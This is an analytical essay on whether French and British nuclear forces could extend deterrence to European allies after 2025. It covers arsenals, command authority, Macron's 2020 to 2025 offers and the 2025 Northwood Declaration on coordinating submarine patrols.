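# French and British Nuclear Deterrence for Europe after 2025, and Whether It Could Withstand a State That Leads in AI

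## Extended deterrence and the forces France and Britain have

France and the United Kingdom are the only European members of NATO with their own nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s, the other European members have relied on a US commitment to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Donald Trump's second presidency, which began in January 2025, has made many of them less sure of that commitment. At Davos in January 2026, Trump said, as he often has, that he was not sure the allies would come to America's aid. The Arms Control Association's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* reports the remark and notes that the allies have invoked their mutual-defence clause only once, in support of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

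France and Britain have responded by offering their own forces a larger part in Europe's defence. Their combined arsenals are less than an eighth the size of Russia's, which raises the question of whether they could replace American protection. Small forces survive by hiding, and a newer worry is that a state with a large enough lead in AI might learn to find the submarines, stop the missiles or cut the communications that carry the order to fire.

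### Deterring an attack on yourself, and on someone else

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a 2026 brochure from the French Ministry of Defence, sets the standard as damage that the aggressor would find absolutely unacceptable. That standard does not require France to have as many warheads as its opponent, and the ministry rejects parity as a goal. A country with 290 warheads can deter one with 4,400 if enough of the 290 would reach their targets.

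In a crude model, suppose an attacker hopes to gain G, would suffer damage D if the defender retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at p. The attack is not worthwhile when p × D is larger than G. Nuclear weapons make D so large that even a small p can deter. If the damage is a hundred times the gain, a 2 per cent chance of retaliation is enough in theory.

Governments don't reason this neatly, and p and G can fall together. If an attacker goes for one border town instead of a country, G shrinks, but so does p, because few people will believe in a nuclear war over a border town. *French nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the defence staff, telling parliament in 2023 that France avoids naming any threshold for use because an adversary would manoeuvre beneath it.

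Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's threat to use its weapons in defence of an ally. Its weak term is p, because a state that fires for an ally invites the enemy to destroy cities it still has, whereas a state that fires to avenge its own cities has already lost them. An enemy may therefore doubt that a state would fire for an ally.

Charles de Gaulle built the French nuclear force because he suspected that the United States would not risk its own cities to defend Europe. In a speech at the École Militaire in Paris on 3 November 1959, he argued that nuclear parity between the United States and the Soviet Union had changed how credible the American guarantee was, according to *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* by Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute. The guarantee had carried little risk for the United States while the Soviets could do little damage to American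 cities, but once they could destroy those cities, honoring it meant risking New York to defend Hamburg.

De Gaulle's argument for a French bomb also casts doubt on France's current wish to protect others, because it applies to risking Lyon for Warsaw just as well as to risking New York for Hamburg. However, a war that reached Warsaw would threaten France much sooner than the United States, so a French president has more at stake. That raises p by an amount nobody can measure, but it does not reduce the damage Russia could do to France afterwards.

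The threat also depends on the weapons surviving an enemy's first strike. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy a state's nuclear forces before it can use them. Missiles in fixed silos are good targets for such a strike. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that missiles with several separately aimed warheads made this problem worse because one missile can destroy up to ten silos. The attacker can therefore destroy more missiles than it uses, and the other side feels pressure to fire early in a crisis.

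France and Britain have no missile silos. Their main weapon is the missile submarine, a nuclear-powered boat that carries long-range nuclear missiles and tries to stay hidden on patrol. Boats in port and aircraft on runways are easy enough to hit, so the success of a counterforce strike on either country would depend on destroying the one or two boats at sea.

### How the American guarantee works

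The legal basis for extended deterrence in NATO is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, under which the members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each member must assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force but does not have to. The text does not mention nuclear weapons. According to NATO, the United States committed nuclear weapons to the alliance in July 1953, and the first American battlefield nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954.

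NATO owns no nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *NATO nuclear policy* (2021) stresses that the alliance's three nuclear members keep absolute custody and control of their own weapons, even those they assign to NATO or station abroad. For deterrence, the alliance relies mostly on American long-range forces, which consist of missiles in the United States, bombers, and submarines at sea. These forces would have to carry out any large attack on Russia, and most of them are an ocean away from the European allies they protect.

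Nuclear sharing places part of the American arsenal on allied territory. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs at six or seven air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. The bomb has a guided tail and an adjustable yield of 0.3 to 50 kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb released about 15). Several allies supply trained crews and dual-capable aircraft, which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. In a war, an allied pilot could deliver an American bomb, but only if the US president had released it. Other allies help with conventional aircraft, as Finland and Sweden did in October 2025 at Steadfast Noon, the yearly nuclear exercise.

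A hundred or so bombs add little to an arsenal of 3,700 warheads, and their use is mostly political. They put American weapons and personnel where the fighting would be, which makes it harder for the United States to stand aside, and they let the host countries share the risk and have a say in the planning. Nuclear sharing is thus an attempt to raise p in the sum above.

The allies do this planning in the Nuclear Planning Group, which they set up in December 1966. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the group usually brings together defence ministers and decides by consensus on nuclear policy, doctrine, force posture and exercises. The United States chairs its senior advisory body, the High Level Group. Every ally belongs, with or without nuclear weapons, except France, which has chosen to stay out. Britain had a permanent seat from the start, when the group had only seven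 members at a time.

On 18 June 2026 the group's ministers issued a statement calling the alliance's strategic nuclear forces "the supreme guarantee of Allied security" (NATO, 2026). The alliance's standing description of its policy, updated a month earlier, adds "particularly those of the United States". The ministers left that phrase out, but their statement is only five sentences long, so the omission may mean nothing. According to the UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*, it was the group's first such statement since 2007, and a senior NATO official told reporters that the ministers had reconfirmed the American guarantee "beyond doubt". An official in that position could hardly have said otherwise, but the bombs, the aircraft and the exercises were all in place in mid-2026, and the official reported no discussion of changing the guarantee.

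NATO also credits the British and French forces with their own contribution to deterrence. An adversary has to reckon with separate decisions in Washington, London and Paris, and dissuading one government from responding would still leave the other two free to do so. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Moscow thought each of the three had a 20 per cent chance of firing, and the decisions were independent. The chance that at least one fired would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Without Washington, it would be 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent.

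That is a smaller drop than one might expect, but it makes the French and British deterrent look stronger than it is. The three decisions would not be independent, since an American refusal would strongly influence a British prime minister and a French president. A French or British strike would also do less damage than an American one, so a 36 per cent chance of it is a lesser threat.

### The two arsenals

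The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest of each stockpile is in storage.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Of these, deployed | Missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 |
| China | 620 | 34 (very uncertain) | 6 |
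| France | 290 | 280 | 4 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 |

About 1,800 of the Russian warheads are shorter-range weapons in storage, for use by aircraft, ships, air defences and army missiles. China's total is rising and grew by about 20 in 2025.

| | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 4 Triomphant class | 4 Vanguard class |
| Submarine missiles | 48 M51 (M51.2 and M51.3), enough for three boats | 48 Trident II D5, enough for three boats |
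| Range | More than 9,000 km | More than 10,000 km |
| Submarine warheads | 240, of about 150 kilotons | 120 available for use, of about 100 kilotons |
| Air-launched missiles | ASMPA-R cruise missile, about 50 warheads for about 50 Rafale fighters | None |
| Usually at sea | At least one submarine | One submarine, about 40 warheads |
| Replacement submarines | From the mid-2030s | From the early 2030s |

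Neither government now publishes its total number of warheads, and the two estimates are not equally reliable. France was fairly open about its arsenal for years. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* records that in February 2015 President François Hollande gave the stockpile as 300 warheads, with 48 submarine missiles and 54 cruise missiles. His successor, Emmanuel Macron, ended such disclosures in March 2026, when he also announced an increase in the stockpile. The estimate of 290 French warheads is therefore based on an official figure that was valid until recently.

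Britain stopped disclosing the size of its stockpile earlier, in 2021, when it raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260. The government had promised in 2010 to cut the stockpile to 180 but apparently never did. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of 225 warheads includes 105 in storage, some of them retired warheads that Britain has yet to dismantle and may bring back into use. The other 120 are a better measure of what Britain could fire in a war.

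The force that would survive a surprise attack is smaller still. One boat in each navy is always in long maintenance, which is why each country has missiles for only three. The others rotate through patrol, return and preparation. France says it can send extra boats out at short notice, and in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it had more than one at sea for the first time since the 1980s. Normally, though, each country has one boat on patrol. The British boat carries about 40 warheads. Kristensen and Korda give no figure for the French boat, but 240 warheads across three boats is about 80 each. The surviving European force could therefore be about 120 warheads on two boats. That would still be enough to wreck many cities, but an enemy that found and destroyed one boat would remove a third of the force if the boat was British, or two thirds if it was French.

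The British force shows signs of age and overwork. Its patrols have lengthened from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to a reported 150 to 200 days in recent years because of delays in refitting the Vanguard submarines. The long patrols may have contributed to errors, accidents and staffing problems. French patrols last about 70 days. Britain has also gone more than a decade without a successful test launch of its Trident missiles, which it draws from a pool shared with the US Navy. Kristensen and Korda say the 2024 launch failed because of test equipment attached to the missile, a less alarming cause than a fault in the missile itself. France test-fired the newest version of its M51 missile in November 2023 and brought it into service in October 2025.

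France also has nuclear weapons on aircraft, which Britain gave up in 1998. Forty of its nuclear-capable Rafales fly from land, and ten more can operate from its aircraft carrier, though the carrier does not normally have the warheads aboard. The missile has a range of perhaps 600 kilometres, so the bombers need tanker aircraft to get anywhere near Russia. The defence ministry values the submarines because they are robust and discreet, and the aircraft because they are visible and a president can call them back. Four times a year, the air force rehearses a full nuclear raid with unarmed missiles in an exercise called Poker, partly so that others will see it.

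The aircraft also suit a distinctive feature of French doctrine: France reserves the right to carry out a single limited nuclear strike as a "final warning", to show an aggressor that it has crossed a line and to restore deterrence before the conflict escalates further. Britain may have a lower-yield version of its warhead, but it could launch a nuclear strike only from a submarine.

Britain plans to give its air force a nuclear role again, with at least 12 American-made F-35A fighters at RAF Marham in Norfolk. Under nuclear sharing, British pilots would fly the aircraft, which could carry American bombs in a crisis, but the bombs would stay under American control, as the UK government's August 2026 booklet *The UK's nuclear deterrent* states. The aircraft therefore don't address the worry that an American president might refuse to act.

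### Who gives the order, and for whom

In France, Britain and the United States, a single person can order nuclear use, and no ally can compel that person to do so. In France it is the president, and the defence ministry bases this authority on the president's direct election by the whole country. By law, the chief of the defence staff ensures that the order reaches the submarines and air bases. Accounts conflict about the role of the president's military adviser, who reportedly held half of the codes under earlier presidents. In Britain it is the prime minister, even when the weapons are part of a NATO response, as the UK government specified in 2022. The UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister* reports that Luke Pollard, a defence minister, repeated this rule to Parliament after Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their forces. The US president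 controls the use of American weapons, including the bombs in Europe.

The two European governments differ more over whom they promise to defend. Britain has declared its nuclear force to the defence of NATO since 1962. It would consider using the weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, which expressly include the defence of its NATO allies. It is deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale it would use them. Estonia and Poland at least have a published British government statement that the force exists partly to defend them, and their ministers can discuss it with British ministers in the Nuclear Planning Group.

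French doctrine is based on protecting "vital interests", which no French government has ever defined exactly. The phrase has been central to policy since the French Ministry of Defence's White Paper, *Livre blanc sur la défense nationale* (1972). The paper placed those interests in French territory and its approaches, but acknowledged that Western Europe would benefit indirectly from French strategy. In the Académie de Strasbourg's *De la défense des frontières à la défense sans frontières* (2016), a French lecturer summarised the doctrine of those years as the idea that the bomb made the frontier sacred.

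That summary gets the emphasis right but is too narrow a description of what presidents believed. According to Kristensen and colleagues, French leaders during and after the Cold War thought the country's vital interests extended beyond its borders, but would not say how far. The French government's 1994 White Paper again put national independence and the defence of vital interests first, with the nuclear force as the guarantee. In 1995, France and Britain issued a statement at Chequers linking their vital interests, and in 2020 Macron said France's vital interests had a "European dimension".

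France justified the vagueness to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by arguing that an aggressor that knew exactly when France would fire could calculate the risk of an attack and stay just below the threshold. This is sensible enough for deterring an enemy, but it works less well for allies, who want to know whether an attack on them would cross that threshold.

The 2026 brochure answers them only in part. A French president may consider allies' interests, but the decision will remain sovereign and will always rest on an assessment of France's own vital interests. Allies such as Poland or Estonia must therefore guess whether the French president at the time would see their defeat as a mortal danger to France.

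## Macron's offers to talk, from 2020 to 2025

Macron first invited other European countries to discuss the French deterrent on 7 February 2020, in a speech to officers at the École de Guerre, a staff college in Paris. Few governments responded. He made the offer again in early 2025, and this time several governments wanted to talk. His terms had changed little, but the allies had become much less sure of the United States.

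### The speech of February 2020

*Discours du Président Emmanuel Macron sur la stratégie de défense* (2020) contains two offers. Macron proposed a "strategic dialogue" with any European partner that was ready for one, about the role of French nuclear weapons in Europe's collective security. He also said these partners could be associated with French nuclear forces' exercises, without specifying whether they would fly in them or only watch. He hoped the dialogue and exercises would give Europeans a common strategic culture, meaning similar habits of thinking about war and nuclear risk. France was outside NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, so its allies had few regular chances to learn how it would handle a nuclear crisis, and even watching an exercise would have taught them something.

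Macron said in the speech that the decision to use the weapons would stay French and that France would never join NATO's nuclear planning. He also ruled out a graduated response, in which a state answers an attack with a few nuclear weapons and adds more if the enemy continues. France would go no further than its single final warning. He did not promise to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. At the Munich Security Conference eight days later, he said that France was ready for joint exercises with its partners but would not take part in NATO's nuclear exercises, according to the English text in *President sets out vision for Europe's future security*, published by the French Embassy in New Zealand.

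Experts disagreed about how much of this was new. Macron's statement that France's vital interests had a European dimension had plenty of precedents. François Mitterrand raised the possibility of a European nuclear doctrine in 1992, and Hollande said in 2015 that France could not define its vital interests on a purely national scale, as the journalist Escalona (2025) recounts in *La dissuasion française « européenne » fracture la classe politique*. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), in *France and Germany Need a Dialogue on Nuclear Policy* (2020), saw no real step beyond earlier French positions. De Champchesnel (2025), of the French defence ministry's research institute, agreed in *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence* that the fundamentals of the doctrine had not changed, but singled out the invitation to exercises as concrete. The invitation was concrete, but it does little for deterrence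 if few governments accept it.

Few allies took up the offer in Macron's 2020 speech, and it led to hardly any concrete projects, according to Fayet (2026) in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*. Macron's recent record was part of the problem. In the summer of 2019 he had begun a diplomatic opening to Russia, and that November he had told *The Economist* that NATO was "brain dead" (Duclos 2020, *After Munich, a Macron doctrine on strategic affairs*). He also had a habit of launching initiatives without explaining their goals to the allies, or even announcing them beforehand, according to *The search for freedom of action*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

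The speech itself did not help Macron's offer. He insisted that Europeans did not face a choice between defending themselves with Washington and without it. But he also told them to listen to the Americans, who he said were warning that they would not be Europe's protector of last resort forever, and he called for gradually rebuilding trust with Russia. *Nuclear Deterrence in French Security Policy* (2020), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), said that the nuclear proposals deserved close attention, but that his call for a separate European approach to arms control would probably be hard to accept because it could divide Europe from the United States.

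Joining in would have given a country such as Poland a place in some French exercises, but it risked annoying the United States, which guaranteed Poland's security. As long as the American guarantee looked sound, the exercises were not worth that risk. In DGAP's view, Germany also needed to hold its own nuclear debate before it could usefully have one with France.

### What changed in early 2025

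European doubts about the guarantee are older than Trump's second term. Even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States went on giving priority to the Indo-Pacific, and a bipartisan commission of its Congress warned that it now faced two nuclear peers, Russia and China, as RAND analysts point out in The Conversation's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). Macron kept the subject alive in these years. In an April 2024 speech he called the French deterrent a "critical element" of the continent's defence, Defence Matters reports. But the allies' interest grew sharply only in February 2025, when the new US administration gave them several reasons to worry within about two weeks:

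- **12 February.** Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, set out the administration's position on NATO and Ukraine in Brussels. Its message to the European allies was that they had to ensure their own conventional security, Escalona writes, at a time when about 100,000 American soldiers in Europe were contributing to it.
- **14 February.** Vice-President JD Vance attacked European governments in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, later called it a slap in the face. His remark is in the record of a French parliamentary debate on Ukraine, the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du lundi 3 mars 2025* (2025).
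- **24 February.** At the United Nations, the United States voted with Russia and North Korea against a resolution on Ukraine that its European allies supported. Boris Vallaud, who spoke for the Socialists in the same debate, said the United States had never before sided with those two countries against its European allies.
- **28 February.** Trump berated the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in front of television cameras in the Oval Office. François Bayrou, then France's prime minister, summed up the message to Zelensky as an ultimatum to make a deal with Putin or lose American support.

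Bayrou also objected to Trump's claim that the United States needed Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, and to his announcement of 25 per cent tariffs on European goods. He said senior American officials had told Europeans to choose between NATO's protection and their rules for online platforms. If that is accurate, this complaint bears most directly on the guarantee, because the officials made American protection depend on an unrelated commercial dispute.

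These accounts come from French politicians, who had an interest in telling the story this way. Bayrou told the deputies twice in a row that France had been right all along about relying on America. Escalona is more careful, and notes that the administration had not threatened to withdraw its nuclear protection. But the allies now thought Trump less likely to risk a nuclear war for them, and his desire to take Greenland from Denmark had given them good reason to think so.

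On 21 February, two days before he won the German election, Friedrich Merz said Germany should ask Britain and France whether their nuclear protection could extend to it. A week later, Macron told Portuguese television that he was available for such a discussion if it helped "to build a European force", as translated in The Jerusalem Post.

### The objection that France must not share its bomb

Macron's opponents on the left and right took this as an offer to share the deterrent, and attacked it in the parliamentary debate of 3 March. Éric Ciotti, who leads a small right-wing party allied with the far right, called it a profanation of de Gaulle's doctrine. Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Rally said that to share deterrence was to abolish it. She argued that only a leader with a national and popular mandate can legitimately order a nuclear strike, and repeated the usual French argument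 for keeping an aggressor uncertain. A committee of allies would have no such mandate, and a list of protected countries would remove some of the uncertainty.

Saintoul had a different objection. He said the French had not believed for seventy years that an ally would stake its nuclear credibility on them, and asked how they could now persuade friends and enemies that they would do it for others. His argument applies to France the old doubt about whether the United States would risk New York to defend Hamburg.

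The armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, replied that nobody had proposed sharing and that Macron had never used the word. He said France would continue to make and control the weapons and decide on their use. He added that protecting neighbours was not new, since de Gaulle had told the French armed forces in a 1964 written instruction that an attack on West Germany or the Benelux countries would involve France's vital interests.

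That is a good answer to Ciotti and to most of what Le Pen said. De Gaulle evidently saw no conflict between keeping sole control of the bomb and planning to use it, if necessary, to defend more than French territory. But it does not answer Saintoul, because an instruction to one's own forces is not a promise to an ally, and neither shows that a president would carry it out. Escalona thinks Saintoul's doubt also has force because allies have to consider who might be president after the 2027 election.

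### The address of 5 March 2025

In a televised address two days after the debate, Macron said that Russia had become a threat to France and Europe and planned to add 300,000 soldiers, 3,000 tanks and 300 fighter aircraft by 2030. He said he wanted to believe that the United States would stay at Europe's side, but that Europe had to be ready in case it did not (Élysée, *Adresse aux Français*, 2025).

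The nuclear passage is only a few sentences long. Macron described the deterrent as French "from end to end". He said he had decided, in response to Merz's "historic call", to open a strategic debate on protecting France's allies on the continent with it. Whatever happened, he said, the decision to use it would stay with the French president, which was also his answer to Le Pen and Ciotti.

Macron's 2020 offer to discuss the role of French weapons in collective security had been vague, but in this address he talked about protecting allies with them. PISM's *France Invites Allies to a Debate on Extending its Nuclear Deterrent* (2025) describes the address as the furthest a French president had publicly gone towards that. The change of tone on Russia probably mattered too, at least in Warsaw and the Baltic capitals, because those governments no longer had to wonder whether Macron's nuclear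 offer came with a plan for reconciliation with Moscow.

Even so, Macron had opened a debate about protection without extending any. Lecornu told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale (2025) on 9 April that French doctrine had not changed, but that most European capitals now looked at it differently. This was sensible reassurance for deputies who feared that Macron was giving the deterrent away, but an Estonian official could fairly have asked what France was offering.

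### The interview of 13 May 2025 and its conditions

Macron was more specific about hardware in an interview with the French channel TF1 on 13 May. He pointed to the American bombs already based in Europe and said France was ready to discuss doing something similar, the German broadcaster DW reported. *Freedom is not for free* (Tilenni, 2025) identifies Poland as one possible host. This went well beyond inviting allies to exercises, because French nuclear-armed aircraft on Polish soil would be visible to Russia every day and would put French crews in the path of an attack.

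He attached three conditions, which Cormarie and Galleri (2025) quote in *Can France Overcome Its Own Nuclear Doctrine?*:

1. **"France will not pay for others' security."** This rules out a French guarantee at French expense. A host would presumably have to cover the shelters, guards and fuel for any French aircraft it received. Macron did not say whether it would also have to contribute to new aircraft or warheads, which would cost far more.
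2. **The arrangement must take nothing away from France's own security.** This rules out sending so much of the existing force abroad that France itself would be short. Ten Rafales in Poland, for example, would be a quarter of the nuclear-capable fleet that flies from land. A permanent deployment of that size would probably require a larger force. Fayet told Escalona that programmes to expand the arsenal take decades.
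3. **Only the French president would decide on use.** This rules out a joint decision, an allied veto and any commitment to fire automatically if Russia crossed a border.

The US president keeps the same control under nuclear sharing, but allied pilots take part in the operation. Macron was talking about French aircraft, so a host country would have no such role. It would help to pay, and become a more important target, in return for protection it had no right to demand.

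The interviewer asked Macron whether he would accept the added risk to France of defending allies. Cormarie and Galleri write that he deflected the question and denied that anyone was seriously considering such questions, though they note that people had recently been asking whether France would risk losing Paris to defend Helsinki. A president can hardly say yes to that on live television, and saying no would have ended the discussion. Still, Macron did not answer the question on which extended deterrence depends.

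### What was still unclear in mid-2025

Macron had not named the countries he had in mind. In March he spoke of "our allies on the European continent", which might mean all of NATO's European members, including Norway and Turkey, or only those in the European Union. In May he said he would talk to all interested partners. Letting countries volunteer spares France from drawing up a list, but it could make a country that stayed away look unprotected.

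He was no clearer about which kinds of attack would count. Fayet told Escalona that a hundred Russian soldiers crossing the Estonian border would not endanger France's vital interests, and that a conventional response would be better. Stéphane Audrand, an independent defence consultant, describes a much harder case, in which Russia uses a nuclear weapon on a battlefield and kills a few thousand European soldiers. He doubts that France could credibly respond with the core of its deterrent even then, and thinks it lacks intermediate options for a grave crisis that does not threaten its survival. The commentary in The Conversation raises a similar concern about Russian pressure on a Baltic state, backed by nuclear threats. Fayet suggested that France could reassure its allies by writing clearer commitments into bilateral treaties that also refer to shared vital interests. That would make the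 threat more believable in the cases the treaties covered, but would give up some of the ambiguity that Le Pen wanted to preserve.

The comparison with American bombs suggested that France might store warheads in allied countries in peacetime, but Macron had only said he would discuss it. He did not say whether the aircraft would stay for years or visit for a week, or whether the arsenal would grow to make up for their absence. He also had not settled what conventional forces would go with them. Audrand wanted French and British battlegroups in every country on Europe's eastern flank, so that French and British soldiers would be in the fighting from the start. Macron told TF1 that he would define the framework "in the weeks and months to come". He did so in a speech on 2 March 2026, which OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) discusses.

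## The Northwood Declaration of July 2025

Macron reached an agreement with Britain before he defined his terms for the other allies. On 10 July 2025, he and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, issued a joint statement at Northwood, a military headquarters north-west of London. They announced that France and Britain could coordinate their nuclear forces, and that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. The statement is under 300 words and defines none of its main terms, so its value to an ally depends on how those terms are read.

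### What the two leaders agreed

In the *Northwood Declaration* (UK Government, 2025), the French and British leaders state that their nuclear forces "are independent, but can be coordinated". Kippen (2025), in *UK-French Nuclear Cooperation in a New Nuclear Age*, points out that this could be a commitment to coordinate or only an acknowledgement that coordination is possible. The leaders later say they have decided to deepen their coordination, which commits them to some of it, but they listed no specific measures and set no timetable.

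"Independent" is the firmer word. In *Lancaster House 2.0* (Healey, 2025), a written statement to Parliament the next day, the defence secretary repeated that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. He also promised to strengthen the two countries' ability to make "joint decisions if needed". The two statements are compatible if a joint decision means that the president and the prime minister agree on what to do and then each order their own forces to do it. Neither could fire the other's weapons or stop the other from firing.

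The most important sentence for allies is the leaders' promise that both countries would respond to any "extreme threat to Europe". The leaders do not say what would count as extreme, or where Europe ends. Read literally, "Europe" includes Ukraine, which is outside NATO. They also do not say that the response would be nuclear. Britain and France responded to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine with sanctions and later with cruise missiles for the Ukrainian air force, and a similar response would satisfy the wording.

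The argument that the response could be nuclear rests on the surrounding text. Allard (2025), in *Reading between the lines of the new France-UK nuclear entente*, notes that the leaders leave the nature of the response open, but say elsewhere that their nuclear weapons exist to deter "the most extreme threats". She infers that the two countries may now prepare for crises involving both arsenals, and even plan joint responses. *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, suggests more modestly that, in some cases, Britain and France would meet a major non-nuclear threat with a joint non-nuclear response.

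The line that Allard quotes covers only extreme threats to "our nations and our vital interests". Healey made the same distinction in Parliament. He warned that anyone threatening the vital interests of Britain or France could face the combined nuclear forces of both, but on threats to Europe he only repeated the promise of a response. A Lithuanian minister would probably want to know whether that difference was deliberate.

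The leaders could defend this vagueness the way France defends the vagueness of its vital interests. An early 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, *Northwood Declaration*, argues that "extreme threats" adds a shared category alongside each country's own vital interests, and so widens the range of attacks that might bring a coordinated response. It also warns that this ambiguity can cause friction with allies if nobody explains it to them, and recommends doing so in private.

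The leaders also set up the Nuclear Steering Group to provide political direction for their work on "nuclear policy, capabilities and operations". The French presidency and the British Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, lead it together. France and Britain already had a Joint Nuclear Commission, which has discussed policy and doctrine since 1992, and regular talks between their military staffs. The new group has no authority over the weapons, but it is closer to the two people who can order a launch, and its remit includes operations.

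The UK Government's *Lancaster House 2.0*, a longer declaration from the same day, describes part of the group's agenda. The two governments pledged to understand each other's nuclear doctrine and plans better, coordinate decisions better in peacetime and in a crisis, and make more use of each other's research facilities.

### What was new compared with 1995 and 2010

The Northwood Declaration repeats a sentence that John Major and Jacques Chirac first agreed at a summit in October 1995, in what became the Chequers Declaration. It said they could not see a threat to the vital interests of one country that would not also threaten those of the other. At their press conference, reproduced in the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Joint Press Conference with President Chirac* (1995), a reporter asked whether this was like NATO's promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Chirac said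 he did not need to elaborate much, and spoke of the two countries' political, economic, cultural and geographical ties. Major repeated the sentence in slightly different words, and neither leader said what his country would do if the other were attacked.

Major and Chirac left the practical side to the Joint Nuclear Commission, according to The Independent's *Major and Chirac cuddle up for entente nucleaire*. That week, officials at the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence told the newspaper that they knew of no proposals to give the announcement substance. They ruled out any arrangement in which either country would depend on the other's weapons for protection.

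The next agreement was more substantial but narrower. In November 2010, the two countries signed a pair of treaties at Lancaster House in London. One of them, Teutates, addresses their need to know that ageing warheads would still work, now that neither country conducts nuclear tests. Scientists can study this by crushing a mock-up of a warhead's core with ordinary explosives and X-raying it at the critical moment. The field is called hydrodynamics because metals flow like liquids under such pressure. The machines are very expensive, so the two governments agreed to share a set, called EPURE, at Valduc in France, with a supporting technology centre at Aldermaston in England.

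Britain and France did not agree to share what they learned at Valduc. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2012) allows only British staff to work in the British area and only French staff in the French one, and each country runs its own trials without scrutiny from the other. Access lasts for 50 years. France carried out the first experiment in October 2014, according to CEA, the French atomic energy commission.

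Teutates is therefore mostly a way to save money on a laboratory, but it is a much firmer commitment than Northwood. Once the governments had approved funding for the second phase, either had to give ten years' notice to leave, with an exception for conflicting treaty obligations. The 2025 declaration is a political statement, and a later president or prime minister could ignore it. An earlier political statement, Number 10's *UK–France Summit 2010 Declaration on Defence and Security Co-operation* (2010), promised that Britain would fit its future aircraft carrier with catapults so that French jets could use it, but Britain dropped the plan less than two years later.

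Two parts of the Northwood Declaration had no precedent. First, Britain and France extended their nuclear cooperation, which in 2010 had covered keeping warheads reliable, to submarines, aircraft and plans for using them. IISS notes that Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with any country except the United States, and that France had never done so with anyone. Second, the leaders promised a response to threats against Europe. In 1995 they had linked only their own two countries' interests, and the Teutates treaty said only that their forces contributed to Europe's security as a whole.

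### What coordination could mean in practice

Submarine patrols are the most obvious thing to coordinate. OSW's *France and the United Kingdom* (2025) gives submarine deployments as an example of what the Steering Group could oversee.

Each navy has three boats available and normally keeps one at sea, for a total of two. As an example, each might also keep a second boat out for 60 days in every 180, though this schedule is invented and would be hard for Britain's overworked crews to sustain. If the navies chose their 60 days independently, both extra boats would be out on an average of 20 days in 180 (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9), and neither would be out on 80 (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9). If they agreed on dates, they could take turns or send both extra boats out together.

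| In every 180 days | Two boats at sea | Three boats | Four boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination (average) | 80 days | 80 days | 20 days |
| Extra boats take turns | 60 days | 120 days | 0 days |
| Extra boats sail together | 120 days | 0 days | 60 days |

The average is 2.67 boats at sea in every row because coordination lets the governments choose when to have patrols without adding any. If the boats took turns, an enemy planning a counterforce strike would face at least three two-thirds of the time, compared with a little over half without coordination. Sailing together would make sense in a crisis that both governments saw coming. If each navy could manage 90 extra days, they could keep three boats at sea permanently.

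Britain and France could also time their maintenance so that both navies are not short of boats at once, and cover for each other when something breaks. If a fault left Britain with no boat on patrol for a month, the number of European boats on patrol would fall from two to one unless France sent a second. A French boat is roughly estimated to carry 80 warheads and a British one 40, so two French boats would carry about 160, more than the usual 120. If Britain covered for France, the two British boats would carry about 80.

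In either case, one government would have no nuclear-armed submarine at sea. A British prime minister facing a nuclear threat that month would depend on a French president to respond, which the officials of 1995 ruled out. Covering for each other is useful in an emergency, but neither government could make it routine or use it to justify building fewer submarines without giving up the independence both insist on.

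Patrol areas are harder to coordinate, because each navy keeps its boats' positions secret, even from allies. After a British and a French missile submarine collided in 2009, the two navies adopted technical measures to make another collision less likely. They would have to tell each other considerably more to spread their boats out and give an enemy more ocean to search. If they shared a patrol plan, a spy in one navy could expose the boats of both.

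It would be easier to begin with the forces that support the submarines. Allard and CSIS both suggest that each country could help protect the other's boats as they leave port, track Russian forces that hunt submarines, and share intelligence on them. Each country's submarines could also make planned visits to the other's ports as a public signal. None of this requires either side to reveal its targets or patrol areas.

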